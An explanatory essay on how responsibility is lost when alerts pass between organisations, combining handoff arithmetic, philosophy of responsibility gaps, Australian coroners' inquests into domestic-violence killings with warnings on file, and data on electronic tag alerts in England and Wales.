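# Accountability gaps when AI alerts pass through chains of institutions

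## How an alert travels between institutions and how responsibility is lost

An alert is a warning that a machine produces, or a person enters on a record, so that someone will check or act. Many alerts pass from one organisation to another before anyone acts on them. For example, a company's software may scan the messages that pupils write on school accounts and flag one that mentions a weapon. The company's staff look at the message and tell the school, which tells the police. Some machines in these chains use AI. Others follow a fixed rule, such as an electronic ankle tag that sends an alert when its wearer enters a forbidden area. Some alerts are notes that an official typed into a database.

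A false alert warns of a danger that doesn't exist. A missed alert is a real danger that either raised no alert or raised one that nobody acted on. After either failure, each organisation can often show that it did its part. For example, the company flagged the message, the school forwarded it, and the police logged it. There is an accountability gap if nobody can make any person or organisation in the chain answer for the harm.

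### The steps of the chain

An alert goes through seven steps. One organisation may carry out several of them.

| Step | What happens | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | A detector or a person registers a sign of danger | The danger leaves no sign, or something harmless resembles one |
| Filtered | A threshold, a rule or a human reviewer discards alerts that look unimportant | The filter discards a true alert, or lets through so many false ones that people stop reading closely |
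| Passed on | One organisation sends the alert to another | Staff doubt whether they may share it, pick the wrong office, or leave out the detail that made it urgent |
| Received | Someone at the other end opens it and takes charge of it | It sits unread over a weekend while the sender counts it as delivered |
| Judged | Someone decides how serious it is | That person lacks the sender's context, or assumes that the sender has already checked |
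| Acted on | Police, teachers or doctors do something | Nobody is free, help comes late, or officers go to the wrong person |
| Reported back | The last organisation tells the earlier ones what it found | Nobody tells them, and they repeat the mistake |

A handoff is the transfer of an alert, and the duty to deal with it, from one organisation to another. It covers the steps "passed on" and "received", and each organisation keeps its own record of it. The sender's log shows that a message went out, but the duty is transferred only if someone at the receiving organisation accepts it. The two organisations can disagree in good faith about whether that happened.

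Reporting back is easy to neglect because the alert is already closed, but without it nobody can tell how often the chain is wrong. A lawsuit described in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) shows how serious this problem might become, although it concerns an AI tool that predicts patients' need for care rather than one that raises alerts. Families of deceased patients allege that the American insurer UnitedHealth kept using the tool although it knew of a 90% error rate, and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, with the tool as a guide. If the allegation is right, the number of appeals would not have shown how often the tool was wrong.

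### A worked example

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are real dangers. It catches 95% of the dangers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless events. That produces 95 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of the alerts are true.

If harmless events outnumber dangerous ones by ten thousand to one, a detector that catches 95% of dangers and falsely flags one in a thousand harmless events will produce more than nine false alerts in every ten. Its buyer probably does not expect this. The cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of real dangers among all events. With so many harmless events, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Catching every danger would barely raise the share of true alerts (to 100 in 1,100), while cutting the false flags tenfold would raise it to about half.

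However, a stricter threshold usually also removes some true alerts, so somebody has to choose where to set it. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to overlook a cancer but took much less precaution against false positives, which do not kill patients but can cause them considerable expense and distress. In a chain of institutions, one organisation may set the threshold while another deals with the false alerts that result.

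If a detector catches 95 of 100 dangers and the alerts then pass through five handoffs, each of which keeps 95% of the true alerts it receives, the number of alerts falls from 95 to 90, 86, 81, 77 and finally 74. About 26 of the 100 dangers are lost, 5 at the detector and 21 in the handoffs. Every link met a 95% target, so an inspector who checked each office separately would find nothing wrong. For 95 of the 100 dangers to get through, the detector and each handoff would need a rate of about 99.15%.

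Removing links from the chain has a drawback, because the links also filter out false alerts. If each handoff discards half of the false alerts it receives, about 31 of the 1,000 survive, and 74 of the 105 alerts that arrive are true. The police at the end of the chain can act on a list in which 70% of the alerts are true, but could do little with one in which 9% are.

This assumes that failures are independent, so that a true alert has the same 95% chance at every link, whatever happens to it elsewhere. Real failures often share a cause. Suppose that each link, taken alone, would still pass 95% of the true alerts, but that all five would lose the same ones, such as those with a misspelt name. The first link then loses about 5, the others lose none, and 90 arrive. If each link loses different alerts, the losses add up and only 71 arrive. Shared causes therefore improve the average result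 of a chain like this one, but they also concentrate the losses. Every alert may be lost over a three-day holiday weekend, or people whose names the database handles badly may never get help.

Backups also give less protection when a single cause can make them all fail. If two reviewers each miss 5% of dangers independently, they will both miss only one danger in 400. If they miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the core partly melted in 1979, every safety system had at least one backup. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* how a relief valve stuck open and let the cooling water drain away, while a valve left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. To save time and money, managers had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish calls this a common-mode failure, which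 planners had thought too unlikely to prepare for.

Links in the chain can also affect one another. A reviewer who has read forty false alerts in one morning may no longer pass on 95% of the true ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, without enough checking. It can make a second check merely repeat the result of the first.

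### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Some scholars reject the last condition because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include bodies like ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress, sometimes because a parliament takes up their findings. Openness alone does not meet the definition. A software company that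 publishes a yearly count of its alerts has informed the public, but no particular body has questioned it.

Public organisations usually answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Elected representatives, courts, auditors, professional bodies and citizens' groups each apply their own criteria. In a chain of institutions, the forums also examine different actors. School inspectors question the school, a complaints body questions the police, and the software company answers mostly to its customers. Each forum can do its work properly and find that its own actor behaved well, but none has to ask what became of the 26 dangers. A gap can therefore open even where every organisation is accountable to somebody.

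### Many hands

The reverse difficulty arises when one forum faces too many actors. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. He preferred to ask what each official caused and did willingly, and then to examine their excuses one by one.

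Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility despite this problem. It can hold the organisation itself to account, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to what they did. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate. All four were meant for a single organisation, though, and are harder to apply to a chain. A forum that wants to hold "the organisation" to account must first decide which one. A private vendor, a school and a police force have no common head. When the forum applies the individual approach to the worked example, it finds that each person met their target.

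Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She returned to it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote. On her account, people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through a faulty act, and accountability means stepping forward to answer for it. She described four barriers to accountability. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Talk of "bugs" makes errors seem unavoidable, and so nobody's fault. People blame the computer, which cannot answer for the harm, instead of the people who can. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service.

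The five handoffs are somewhat hard to fit into this account. The lost alerts have causes, but perhaps nobody at any link acted wrongly. Any fault lies in the plan of the whole chain, with whoever set five separate targets and never multiplied them together. Often there may be no such person, because each pair of organisations made its own arrangement. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a society can still designate someone as accountable for reasons other than direct responsibility, for instance because they can pay, can explain what happened, or hold a senior post.

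### The responsibility gap and its critics

The problem of many hands affects a chain of clerks with paper files as much as one with software. Matthias argued that learning machines add a new problem. In his account, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the manual. The operator then answers for what the machine does as specified, and the manufacturer for defects. A learning machine breaks this arrangement because its rules change while it is in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did not command it.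 Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

The argument applies to only some of the alerts that institutions exchange, and not to a tag with a fixed rule or a flag that an officer typed in. It applies partly to a detector that its developers train once and then freeze. The detector's rules no longer change, but, as Matthias also stresses, nobody can inspect a neural network and tell what it has learned.

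Daniel Tigard replied that there is no gap. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by John Danaher (2022), presents his argument, if we can trace the outcome to a human, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and machines are not fit subjects for blame, then there is no missing culprit and it was a mistake to demand one. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists Himmelreich, Königs and List alongside Tigard among the philosophers who doubt or deny the gap. *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that people constantly act without full knowledge or control, so if that cancelled responsibility, we could not make sense of holding one another responsible either.

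Tigard's objection to Matthias seems largely right, at least for alerts, because somebody chose the detector, set its threshold and decided who would read the output. But his second case settles the matter by definition, which is little use to a bereaved family, and his first assumes that tracing the humans is the hard part. In a chain of institutions, an investigator may trace everyone involved and still be unable to establish who is responsible.

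Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, starts from the fact that so many people are involved. He distinguishes answering for a harm from being to blame for it. You must answer for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if you did everything right. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck, because they can demand an explanation. Kiener extends this to the engineers, testers, regulators and users behind a self-driving car. A small contribution is no excuse, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. On this view, everyone who handled a lost alert may owe the victims an explanation, including those who met their targets.

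Missed alerts fit the theory less well than crashes do. When a clerk forgets to forward a warning, someone else commits the violence that follows. The clerk may still be among the causes if causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, but not if it means transferring energy. Kiener discusses both theories of causation, but only to ask how much responsibility each person bears. He also exempts a backup that was never called on. Suppose the school loses an alert that the police would have ignored anyway. By this reasoning, the police are not answerable for the harm, and the weakness that will make the next alert fail goes unnoticed.

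### The moral crumple zone

Matthias says his gap could easily be closed by having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this option for the cancer program because the program was meant for places without a pathologist. Alert chains, however, often include many people who check results, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described what tends to happen to them.

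Elish argues that the nearest human operator can serve as a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Headlines blamed Three Mile Island on human error. The operators did make things worse by shutting off pumps, but their control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading they relied on was misleading. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's own automatic braking.

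A handoff from the autopilot to the pilots was central to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot had met that standard, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed. A company that forwards an alert within its agreed time limit is in much the same position as the autopilot, with the recipient in the pilots' place.

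Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the press reported the story. Crumple zones seem more likely when the news is sudden and an operator appears to have had a chance to step in. A reviewer who closed a true alert an hour before an attack fits that description fairly well. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, and it concerns public blame more than legal liability.

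*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls the reviewer's position "nominal responsibility", meaning that someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene. The study drew on 15 papers and on interviews with 27 AI professionals. Nominal responsibility appeared in only three passages from the papers and three from the interviews, while accountability lost between organisations appeared in 24 from each. These counts measure support for a theme, not how often the problem occurs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try within them, so the arrangements themselves have to change. Part of their case is that an AI system cannot be sued or feel remorse, but this matters little where the links in the chain are companies, schools and police forces. Such a chain may lack a forum with the power to question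 every link about the same alert, which a legislature can create.

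## Inquests into killings where a warning was already on file

A coroner can question every organisation in a chain about the same warning. Australian coroners have done this after men killed women they were dating or had lived with, in cases where a public agency already had a warning about the danger on file. In four of these cases, from New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, the response failed at different steps. The warnings were notices in a case-management system, flags on a name or an address, and risk ratings that police officers reached with the help of a form. None came from AI.

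### What a coroner can do

Victoria's coroners investigate about 7,000 deaths and fires a year, according to the Coroners Court of Victoria (2026). They try to establish who died, the medical cause and the circumstances. They may hold an inquest, which is a public hearing with witnesses, or decide the matter on written evidence. Cain (2024), then State Coroner, set out the limits of the role in *Inquest into the Death of Noeline Dalzell*. A coroner does not apportion blame or decide criminal liability, civil liability or discipline. The "circumstances" include only events that are close enough to the death and causally relevant to it. Coroners find facts on the balance of probabilities, but they need stronger evidence to criticise a named person, and should do so only if they are comfortably satisfied that the person caused or contributed to the death.

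Coroners are also responsible for helping to prevent further deaths. They may comment on any matter connected with the death and make recommendations to any minister or public authority. In Victoria, a public body that receives a recommendation must reply in writing within three months and state what it has done or will do, if anything. It may reject the recommendation, but the court publishes its reply. Other states have their own coroners' laws.

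In Bovens's terms, a coroner is a forum much like an ombudsman, because the consequences of an inquest are mostly publicity and, in Victoria, a duty to reply.

### Dannielle Finlay-Jones

In December 2022 Dannielle Finlay-Jones, a 31-year-old teacher's aide, died in a friend's spare bedroom in western Sydney after her third date with Ashley Gaddie. Police charged Gaddie with murder, but he died in April 2024 before trial, according to AAP's *Much-loved teacher's death to be probed years later*. The inquest into her death sat for a week in August 2026.

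Lewin, in *Dannielle Finlay-Jones*, reported the closing address of Donna Ward, the barrister assisting the coroner. Gaddie had convictions for domestic violence, and five women had taken out six protective orders against him between 2016 and 2022. In July 2022 police charged him again and gave him a court date but did not arrest him. Community Corrections, the New South Wales agency that supervises offenders outside prison, received an alert to review his case when possible. The inquest heard that the alert was clearly visible on screen but that "nothing happened". By August it had disappeared. Lewin does not say whether a person or the database generated the alert.

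The lapse became known only through a review after the killing. A statewide review followed, and Ward said that "the closer correctives looked, the more problems they found".

The alert reached the right agency, so the failure was in how the agency handled it. Nobody took charge of the case, and "when possible" set no deadline. Once the alert had gone from the screen, nothing reminded staff to do the review.

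Ward's account is a submission to the coroner, not a finding. Lewin quotes no reply from Community Corrections. The coroner's recommendations should come around February 2027. Even if the coroner accepts everything Ward said, it will be hard to connect the alert to the death, because Finlay-Jones met Gaddie in person only eight days before she died. A review in July could have saved her only if it had led someone to detain or restrict him five months later.

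### Kelly Wilkinson

In Queensland, a police flag about Kelly Wilkinson stayed on record, but the officers who needed it could not see it. Her estranged husband, Brian Earl Johnston, killed Wilkinson, 27, at her Gold Coast home on 20 April 2021 and is serving a life sentence. A police interview she gave on 30 March led officers to mark her file "high risk", according to the television network A&E. The Gold Coast Domestic Violence Prevention Centre, a support service, had also urged police to treat her as high risk. Detective Inspector Newton told the inquest that police put a flag on her name and residence, AAP's *Mother's pleas labelled 'lower priority' before murder* reported.

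On 1 April Wilkinson told police that Johnston had breached a protective order by getting someone else to contact her about returning his property and seeing the children. Police sent officers to respond to the report as a "lower priority" job. Newton said that nothing in the complaint marked it as urgent and that the officers who set the priority would not have known about her high-risk status. The coroner replied, "You are going to have to explain that to me." The police commissioner's barrister said it would take more than a week to provide evidence about the decision, the Shepparton News reported.

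A second barrier was that Senior Constable Julien O'Rourke could not open the support centre's assessment, a PDF, on his police tablet. Wilkinson was listed there as high risk, but O'Rourke, whom she told about messages from a colleague of Johnston's, rated her at medium risk. According to AAP's *Cops missed chances before mum set on fire by husband*, another detective inspector, Paul Fletcher, was unsure whether the newer tablets could open PDFs. The coroner also heard that Fletcher's unit for vulnerable people now had more officers and that Queensland police had become better at responding to victims.

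A message about belongings looks minor unless the reader knows that the man who arranged it is under a protective order and that two organisations have rated the woman at high risk. Both ratings had reached the police, but officers set the incident's priority without the file on the person.

A better view of the flag might not have been enough. The high-risk status called for a proactive response, yet nobody referred Wilkinson to a specialist liaison officer or drew up a safety plan, Tyla reported. Police also gave Johnston bail days before the killing, although a magistrate should have made that decision because of the rape allegations against him, according to The Guardian's *Police improperly granted Kelly Wilkinson's estranged husband bail*. An officer who had accused Wilkinson of "cop shopping", or trying one officer after another, had a disciplinary interview, but police formally disciplined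 nobody, according to a summary of television reporting, *Wilkinson Inquest Exposes Gap Between High-Risk Flag and Police Response* (2026).

The inquest was nearly over in March 2026 when a late submission alleged that Wilkinson had gone to a police counter on 16 April and officers had turned her away. IBTimes UK's *Police Told Kelly Wilkinson to 'Cool Off' When She Asked for Help* reported that this halted the proceedings. Deputy State Coroner Stephanie Gallagher adjourned to have the claim examined and stressed that it was still an allegation. No findings have appeared since, so all of this is still only evidence the inquest heard.

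### Maryam Hamka

The Victorian police who dealt with Toby Loughnane did have his history. He killed his partner, Maryam Hamka, 36, at his Melbourne flat on 11 April 2021, and a court later sentenced him to 28 years in prison for murder. Judge Liberty Sanger, who succeeded Cain as State Coroner, examined the case on written evidence, without an inquest, and published her conclusions in *Finding into Death Without Inquest* in February 2026.

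Police had recorded Loughnane as a perpetrator of family violence 21 times, with six previous partners. He had gone to prison several times and had repeatedly breached protective orders. Police had twice drawn up special plans to manage him, in 2017 to protect his former wife and in 2019 to protect his mother.

On 6 March 2021 he chased Hamka into her mother's house with a knife and locked himself in the toilet with her. Her sister's partner broke down the door with a baseball bat. Hamka had left by the time police arrived, and when they telephoned her she denied having been there. The officers filled in a risk form. The next day the local family violence investigation unit, a specialist police team, rated the incident medium risk and left it with the officer who had attended. If it had rated the risk high, the unit would have overseen the case.

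The officers responded to the incident by arresting Loughnane, and his bail conditions forbade him to contact Hamka. They charged him with assault with a weapon on 6 April. A court made an interim protective order on 1 April, but police did not serve it on him until 15 April, four days after he killed her.

Claire Waterman, of the police's Family Violence Command, defended the medium rating by pointing out that the officers had ticked "yes" for Loughnane's previous family violence incidents, charges for violence, and charges for breaching orders. Sanger replied that a tick does not show whether a man has one earlier incident or a long history of them. The form therefore left out the most telling part of the record before anyone judged it. Waterman also argued that the 2017 plan concerned the danger to his former wife, and that police had not identified the same level of danger to Hamka. Sanger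 agreed that an old plan does not automatically justify a new one, but thought it should have made the officers suspicious.

Before Sanger finished, the court sent the police her proposed criticism. Their lawyers objected that it relied on hindsight, and said the proper test was whether the assessment was reasonable and followed evidence-based policy, given what officers knew at the time. Sanger accepted that the officers had followed policy. But she listed what police records already contained on the day, and cited the force's code of practice, which told officers to use professional judgement. Officers could raise a rating manually, and she thought they should have done so here.

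Sanger rejected only some of the police's explanations. In February 2021 an anonymous caller had reported that a man named Toby was beating a woman at Loughnane's address. Officers went there and found neither of them. Waterman said police could not have inferred from this that Hamka was at risk of family violence, and Sanger agreed. She also made no finding that a high rating would have saved Hamka's life. The result fits the definition of an accountability gap fairly closely, because the coroner thought the rating was wrong but the officers had followed the rules, and she did not link anyone's decision to the death.

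### Noeline Dalzell

The last case involved more organisations than the others, and none of them took charge of it. James Fairhall stabbed Noeline Dalzell, a 49-year-old Aboriginal woman, to death in the Melbourne suburb of Seaford on 4 February 2020, as their three children tried to stop him. Police had responded to 27 incidents of his violence against her since 2003, and the state's Child Protection service had received 23 notifications about the family. Cain held the inquest in April 2024 and published his findings that November.

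On 6 November 2019 a magistrates' court sentenced Fairhall to 55 days in prison for breaching a protective order. He had already served that time, so he left custody that day. He had nowhere to live, and he blamed homelessness for his repeated returns to Dalzell's house, so she needed to know that he was free. The constable who had brought the charges was responsible for telling her, but did not have to be in court and had no deadline, and nobody checked whether the call was made. Police did not contact Dalzell before the release, and Cain could not establish whether the constable told her afterwards.

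The corrections officer responsible for Fairhall did more than the job required. The officer tried to reach Fairhall, told Child Protection about the release, and asked the family violence investigation unit what it was doing. The unit said that it had an "active case". Child Protection staff heard the same phrase and assumed that detectives were trying to find him. In fact the unit was only "passively monitoring" him. Its plan had four parts:

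- passive monitoring, which meant recording how other officers dealt with any new incident
- taking him into custody if an opportunity arose
- spot checks on whether he was obeying the protective order, which nobody ever carried out
- "frontline monitoring" through Dalzell herself, which meant responding when she called

Cain found that the other agencies could not have known how little the unit was doing. He was also concerned that the plan left Dalzell to manage the danger.

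On 19 November Fairhall turned up drunk at her house. The uniformed officers who attended scored the incident as high risk. The specialist unit disagreed and returned the incident to them, but kept responsibility for Fairhall. The uniformed officers could not open the unit's file on him. As in Wilkinson's case, one group of officers handled the incident while another part of the same force held the fuller warning about the person.

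A court issued a warrant for Fairhall's arrest within two days, but police never carried it out. The warrant came from the corrections service, whose warrants had to go by post or document courier before police could enter them in their system. The police had not charged him over the visit of 19 November, so they had no family violence warrant of their own. Supervisors were meant to check unexecuted warrants every month, but there is no evidence that anyone checked this one, and the police still do not know why.

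Another handoff was never completed. The Orange Door, Victoria's entry service for people seeking help with family violence, persuaded Dalzell to accept support from an Aboriginal agency. Staff filled out the referral form but never sent it. On 9 December they told police that they had closed her case because she had accepted the referral. Child Protection closed its file a month later. Cosoleto reported in *Family calls for change after woman murdered by partner* that Fairhall had moved back in with her by then.

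Assistant Commissioner Lauren Callaway told the inquest that the unit was new and had made "a fairly decent endeavour to get the model up and running", but Cain found that the unit's work "fell far short of best practice". When officials discussed who should have led the response, one named The Orange Door, but another objected that it offers only brief, voluntary help. A third said that any agency could have called a meeting, and that with hindsight Child Protection should have done so. Cain concluded that the system risked making family violence "both everyone's responsibility and no-one's responsibility".

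The problem of many hands remained even with all the agencies before one forum. Cain heard five witnesses, all senior officials rather than the officers and caseworkers who had dealt with the family. They could explain policy, but Cain still could not say why the unit had made no plan to support Dalzell, or exactly why police had failed to execute the warrant.

### What cases that ended in death can show

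These four cases cannot show whether agencies usually ignore warnings, because inquests begin with a death. If someone handles a warning well and prevents a killing, that warning does not come before a coroner.

Suppose police flag 1,000 people in a year and five of them go on to kill someone. Police may have stopped 15 others who would have killed, a success rate of 75%, or they may have stopped none. The coroner would see the same five files in either case, each with a warning and a failed response. The inquests would also leave out at least 980 flagged people who would not have killed anyone. Some of those flags would be false and others would concern serious violence short of murder, but the five files would not show how many there were of each.

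This matters for the remedies coroners propose. Sanger may well be right that a record like Loughnane's deserves a high rating, but if many other men have similar records, rating them all as high risk would spread the specialist units more thinly. In Dalzell's case, a corrections officer had asked about referring Fairhall to a panel of agencies for the most dangerous offenders, and a colleague advised that he did not qualify. Cain thought the panel's own coordinators should have decided, with all the information in front of them. But the panel was already short of capacity, taking only five new referrals a month, and Cain would not conclude that it would have accepted Fairhall.

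Everything on Sanger's list was in police records that day, which answers the charge that she used information the officers lacked. Hindsight could still have affected her judgment, because knowing how a case ended can change how much weight each fact seems to deserve. The police's test, under which officers act reasonably whenever they follow policy, would leave nobody accountable for a policy that reduces 21 incidents to one tick.

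Coroners have dealt with hindsight partly by considering whether agencies failed separately from whether those failures caused the death. Luke Batty was 11 when his father killed him at cricket training. Judge Ian Gray found at the inquest that no one could reasonably have foreseen the killing, but he criticised the failure to engage the father in the family violence system and hold him to account (MP News, *Luke's death not foreseeable, inquest finds*, 2015). In Queensland, Deputy State Coroner Jane Bentley found that agencies had failed to recognise the danger Rowan Baxter posed before he murdered Hannah Clarke and their three children in 2020. She also found that he was intent on his plans (Women's Agenda, *Hannah Clarke's 'astounding bravery' recognised as coroner delivers inquest findings*).

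Inquests are better at revealing faults that affect many cases, regardless of how those cases end. One case is enough to prove that corrections warrants went by post, or that the risk form could not record the length of a man's history. If Newton's evidence is right, the officers who ranked Wilkinson's complaint could not have seen anyone else's flag either. An investigation can also compare records that no single agency had compared. After Dalzell's death, a review by two government departments found that The Orange Door had never sent the referral.

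Measuring how often warnings fail would require a sample of all warnings, including those that no death followed. Callaway gives one figure of roughly this kind. In 2020 and 2021, a police operation gave priority to warrants for people on the specialist units' lists, and police reported that it succeeded in 96% of cases. The figure is the force's own and counts warrants, not lives saved, but it led Cain to conclude that the police could execute such warrants when they made them a priority.

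### What became of the recommendations

Cain made 11 recommendations, several of them about sharing information. Victoria has a Central Information Point, which compiles reports on perpetrators from several agencies' records, but staff have to request each report. Cain wanted the government to investigate making the exchange automatic where possible, so that every agency involved would be notified when a prisoner was released, for instance. He wanted police to tell victims about court outcomes, within 48 hours if the offender was high-risk, and to let uniformed officers read the specialist units' files. He also recommended a lead agency and digital warrants.

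The agencies had already objected to much of this at the inquest. Police called fixed deadlines arbitrary and impractical, and said the units' files held more detail than officers attending an incident needed. They also opposed sharing more of their main database, because much of it is unrelated to family violence. The department responsible for Child Protection supported better sharing in principle but not Cain's method, citing cost and the need for legislation. By the time Cain reported, the panel for dangerous offenders had new guidelines, and the state budget had set aside 24 million Australian dollars for information sharing, mainly through the Central Information Point.

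Agencies rarely refuse a coroner's recommendation outright. In the year to September 2025, which includes the Dalzell findings, Victoria's coroners made 239 recommendations. Some went to several bodies, and by April 2026 the Coroners Court of Victoria had received 284 replies. Agencies accepted the recommendation in full in 147 replies (about 52%), accepted part of it or proposed an alternative in 55, were still considering it in 64, and refused it in 18. These figures count only written replies, and agencies may not act on the recommendations they accept.

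The recommendation for an independent evaluation of the family violence units came closest to addressing a limit of inquests, which is that they examine only cases that ended in death. An evaluator could also study the units' ordinary work. Cain wanted the evaluation done before police introduced a new version of their system for ranking cases, to provide a baseline for comparison. The police accepted the idea in principle, but replied that the new version was already on its way and that an outside evaluation would depend on funding.

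When Sanger told them she meant to repeat the recommendation, they raised the same two points. They said Swinburne University would re-evaluate the ranking system before its full introduction, but Cain had also asked about the units' skills and effectiveness. In February 2026, 15 months after Cain's findings, Sanger repeated the recommendation and added that the Victorian government should pay for the evaluation.

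## Alarms from electronic tags in England and Spain

Electronic ankle tags give a broader view than inquests do, because a machine records every alert, not only those followed by a death. The tags follow fixed rules and use no AI. A tag might send an alert when its wearer leaves home during a curfew, enters a forbidden area or lets the battery run down. People at several organisations then have to deal with the alert. The fullest attempt to find out what they do with it is *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report to Parliament on England and Wales by the National Audit Office, the British public spending watchdog.

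### From the tag to the court

About 28,700 people in England and Wales were wearing tags in March 2026, according to official records. Of these, 37% had left prison on condition that they wore one, and 34% were on court bail, awaiting a hearing or trial. The rest were mostly people in immigration cases or serving sentences in the community. Some tags only check whether the wearer is at home, while others track location by satellite or measure alcohol in sweat.

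Two companies run the technical part of the chain. Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring supplies the tags and the monitoring system. Serco fits the tags and staffs a monitoring centre day and night. The Ministry of Justice holds both contracts, and its agency, HM Prison and Probation Service, oversees the work.

Serco's staff review each alert. If they conclude that the wearer may have broken a condition, they notify the police about people on court bail, probation officers about former prisoners and people on community sentences, and the Home Office about immigration cases. The police can arrest someone who breaches bail, but a court decides whether to lock the person up or grant bail again. An alert about someone on bail therefore passes from Allied's equipment through Serco and the police to a judge. The ministry can penalise the two companies under their contracts, but the police and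 the judge are independent of it.

The chain can fail before there is any alert. A court, prison or other body first has to order the tag, and court staff told the auditors that they often type orders by hand during live hearings. The prison and probation service estimates that one order in four contains an error. A new online form was meant to solve this, but 21% of orders submitted through it still had errors in May 2026. If the address is wrong, Serco's officer goes to the wrong home and cannot fit the tag.

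### What happens to 1,000 alerts

A ministry-commissioned review cited by the National Audit Office put the number of alerts at 530,000 to 3 million a year. Across 28,700 people, that is 18 to 105 each. Software errors caused 3% to 10% of the alerts.

Serco's staff must look at every alert, but only 10% to 50% lead to a "breach pack", a set of documents and evidence that Serco sends to officials, who decide what to do. Officials record an outcome for 20% to 27% of the packs. Nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". The table applies these rates to 1,000 alerts.

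| What happens | Using the lowest rates | Using the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Serco closes the alert without a breach pack | 900 | 500 |
| Serco sends officials a breach pack | 100 | 500 |
| Officials record no outcome | 80 | 365 |
| Officials record "no further action" | about 10 | about 65 |
| Officials record some other outcome, such as a warning or a return to prison | about 10 | about 70 |

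So out of 1,000 alerts, somewhere between 10 and 70 lead to a response that anyone can find in the records.

The other 930 or more alerts were not necessarily false. Some of the alerts that Serco closes have an innocent explanation, such as a trip to hospital. "No further action" could mean that the wearer had done nothing wrong, that the breach was real but trivial, or that it was serious but nobody had time to deal with it. The packs with no recorded outcome are even harder to interpret. A probation officer may have settled the matter by phoning the wearer without filling in the form, or may never have opened the pack. These packs may also differ from the others, because officials may be more likely to record an outcome when they have taken action.

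The ministry pays for this system, but its own review could not narrow the yearly number of alerts to within a factor of five. The National Audit Office could not assess how often officials respond to a breach, how quickly, or with what result, because the prison and probation service's routine internal reports covered none of these things. The data best cover the part of the chain run by contractors, whose pay depends on those data.

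The auditors saw how officers handle the packs at one police station. Some packs concerned high-risk offenders whom nobody had been able to monitor for a long time, while others concerned short absences or technical faults. Police often appeared to treat them all alike, although they have discretion to do otherwise. Sorting alerts by danger would be an obvious improvement, but it needs someone who knows both what the tag recorded and what the wearer has done before. Serco has the tag data, and the police and probation service have most of the wearer's history.

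Tags may still do some good when nobody answers the alerts. Ministry evaluations published in 2025 found that reoffending was about 8 percentage points lower among people who wore home-curfew tags during a suspended sentence, and 11 points lower among those on community orders. The evaluations could not fully separate the tag's effect from the curfew's, and tagged people may have differed from untagged people. If the effect is real, some wearers probably behave better because they believe someone is watching. That belief could weaken if they learn how seldom a breach has a recorded consequence.

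### How long a breach takes to reach the police

Serco's contract groups breaches into 24-hour periods that end at 6:59 a.m. If a man on bail enters a street at 7 a.m. on Monday, when a court has forbidden him to enter it, the period ends on Tuesday morning. Serco must notify the police by 10 a.m. that day and send the breach pack by noon on Wednesday, 53 hours after the breach. If he enters at 6:59 a.m. on Tuesday instead, the deadlines are the same, but the pack is due about 29 hours after the breach.

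The first notification could come much sooner than the pack, but police told the auditors that it used to contain too little detail for them to arrest anyone, though this had improved. Serco also works faster than its contract requires, and in February 2026 it sent packs an average of 20 hours after the alert. Quicker arrangements apply to fewer than 100 people whom officials consider especially dangerous, including some terrorism cases.

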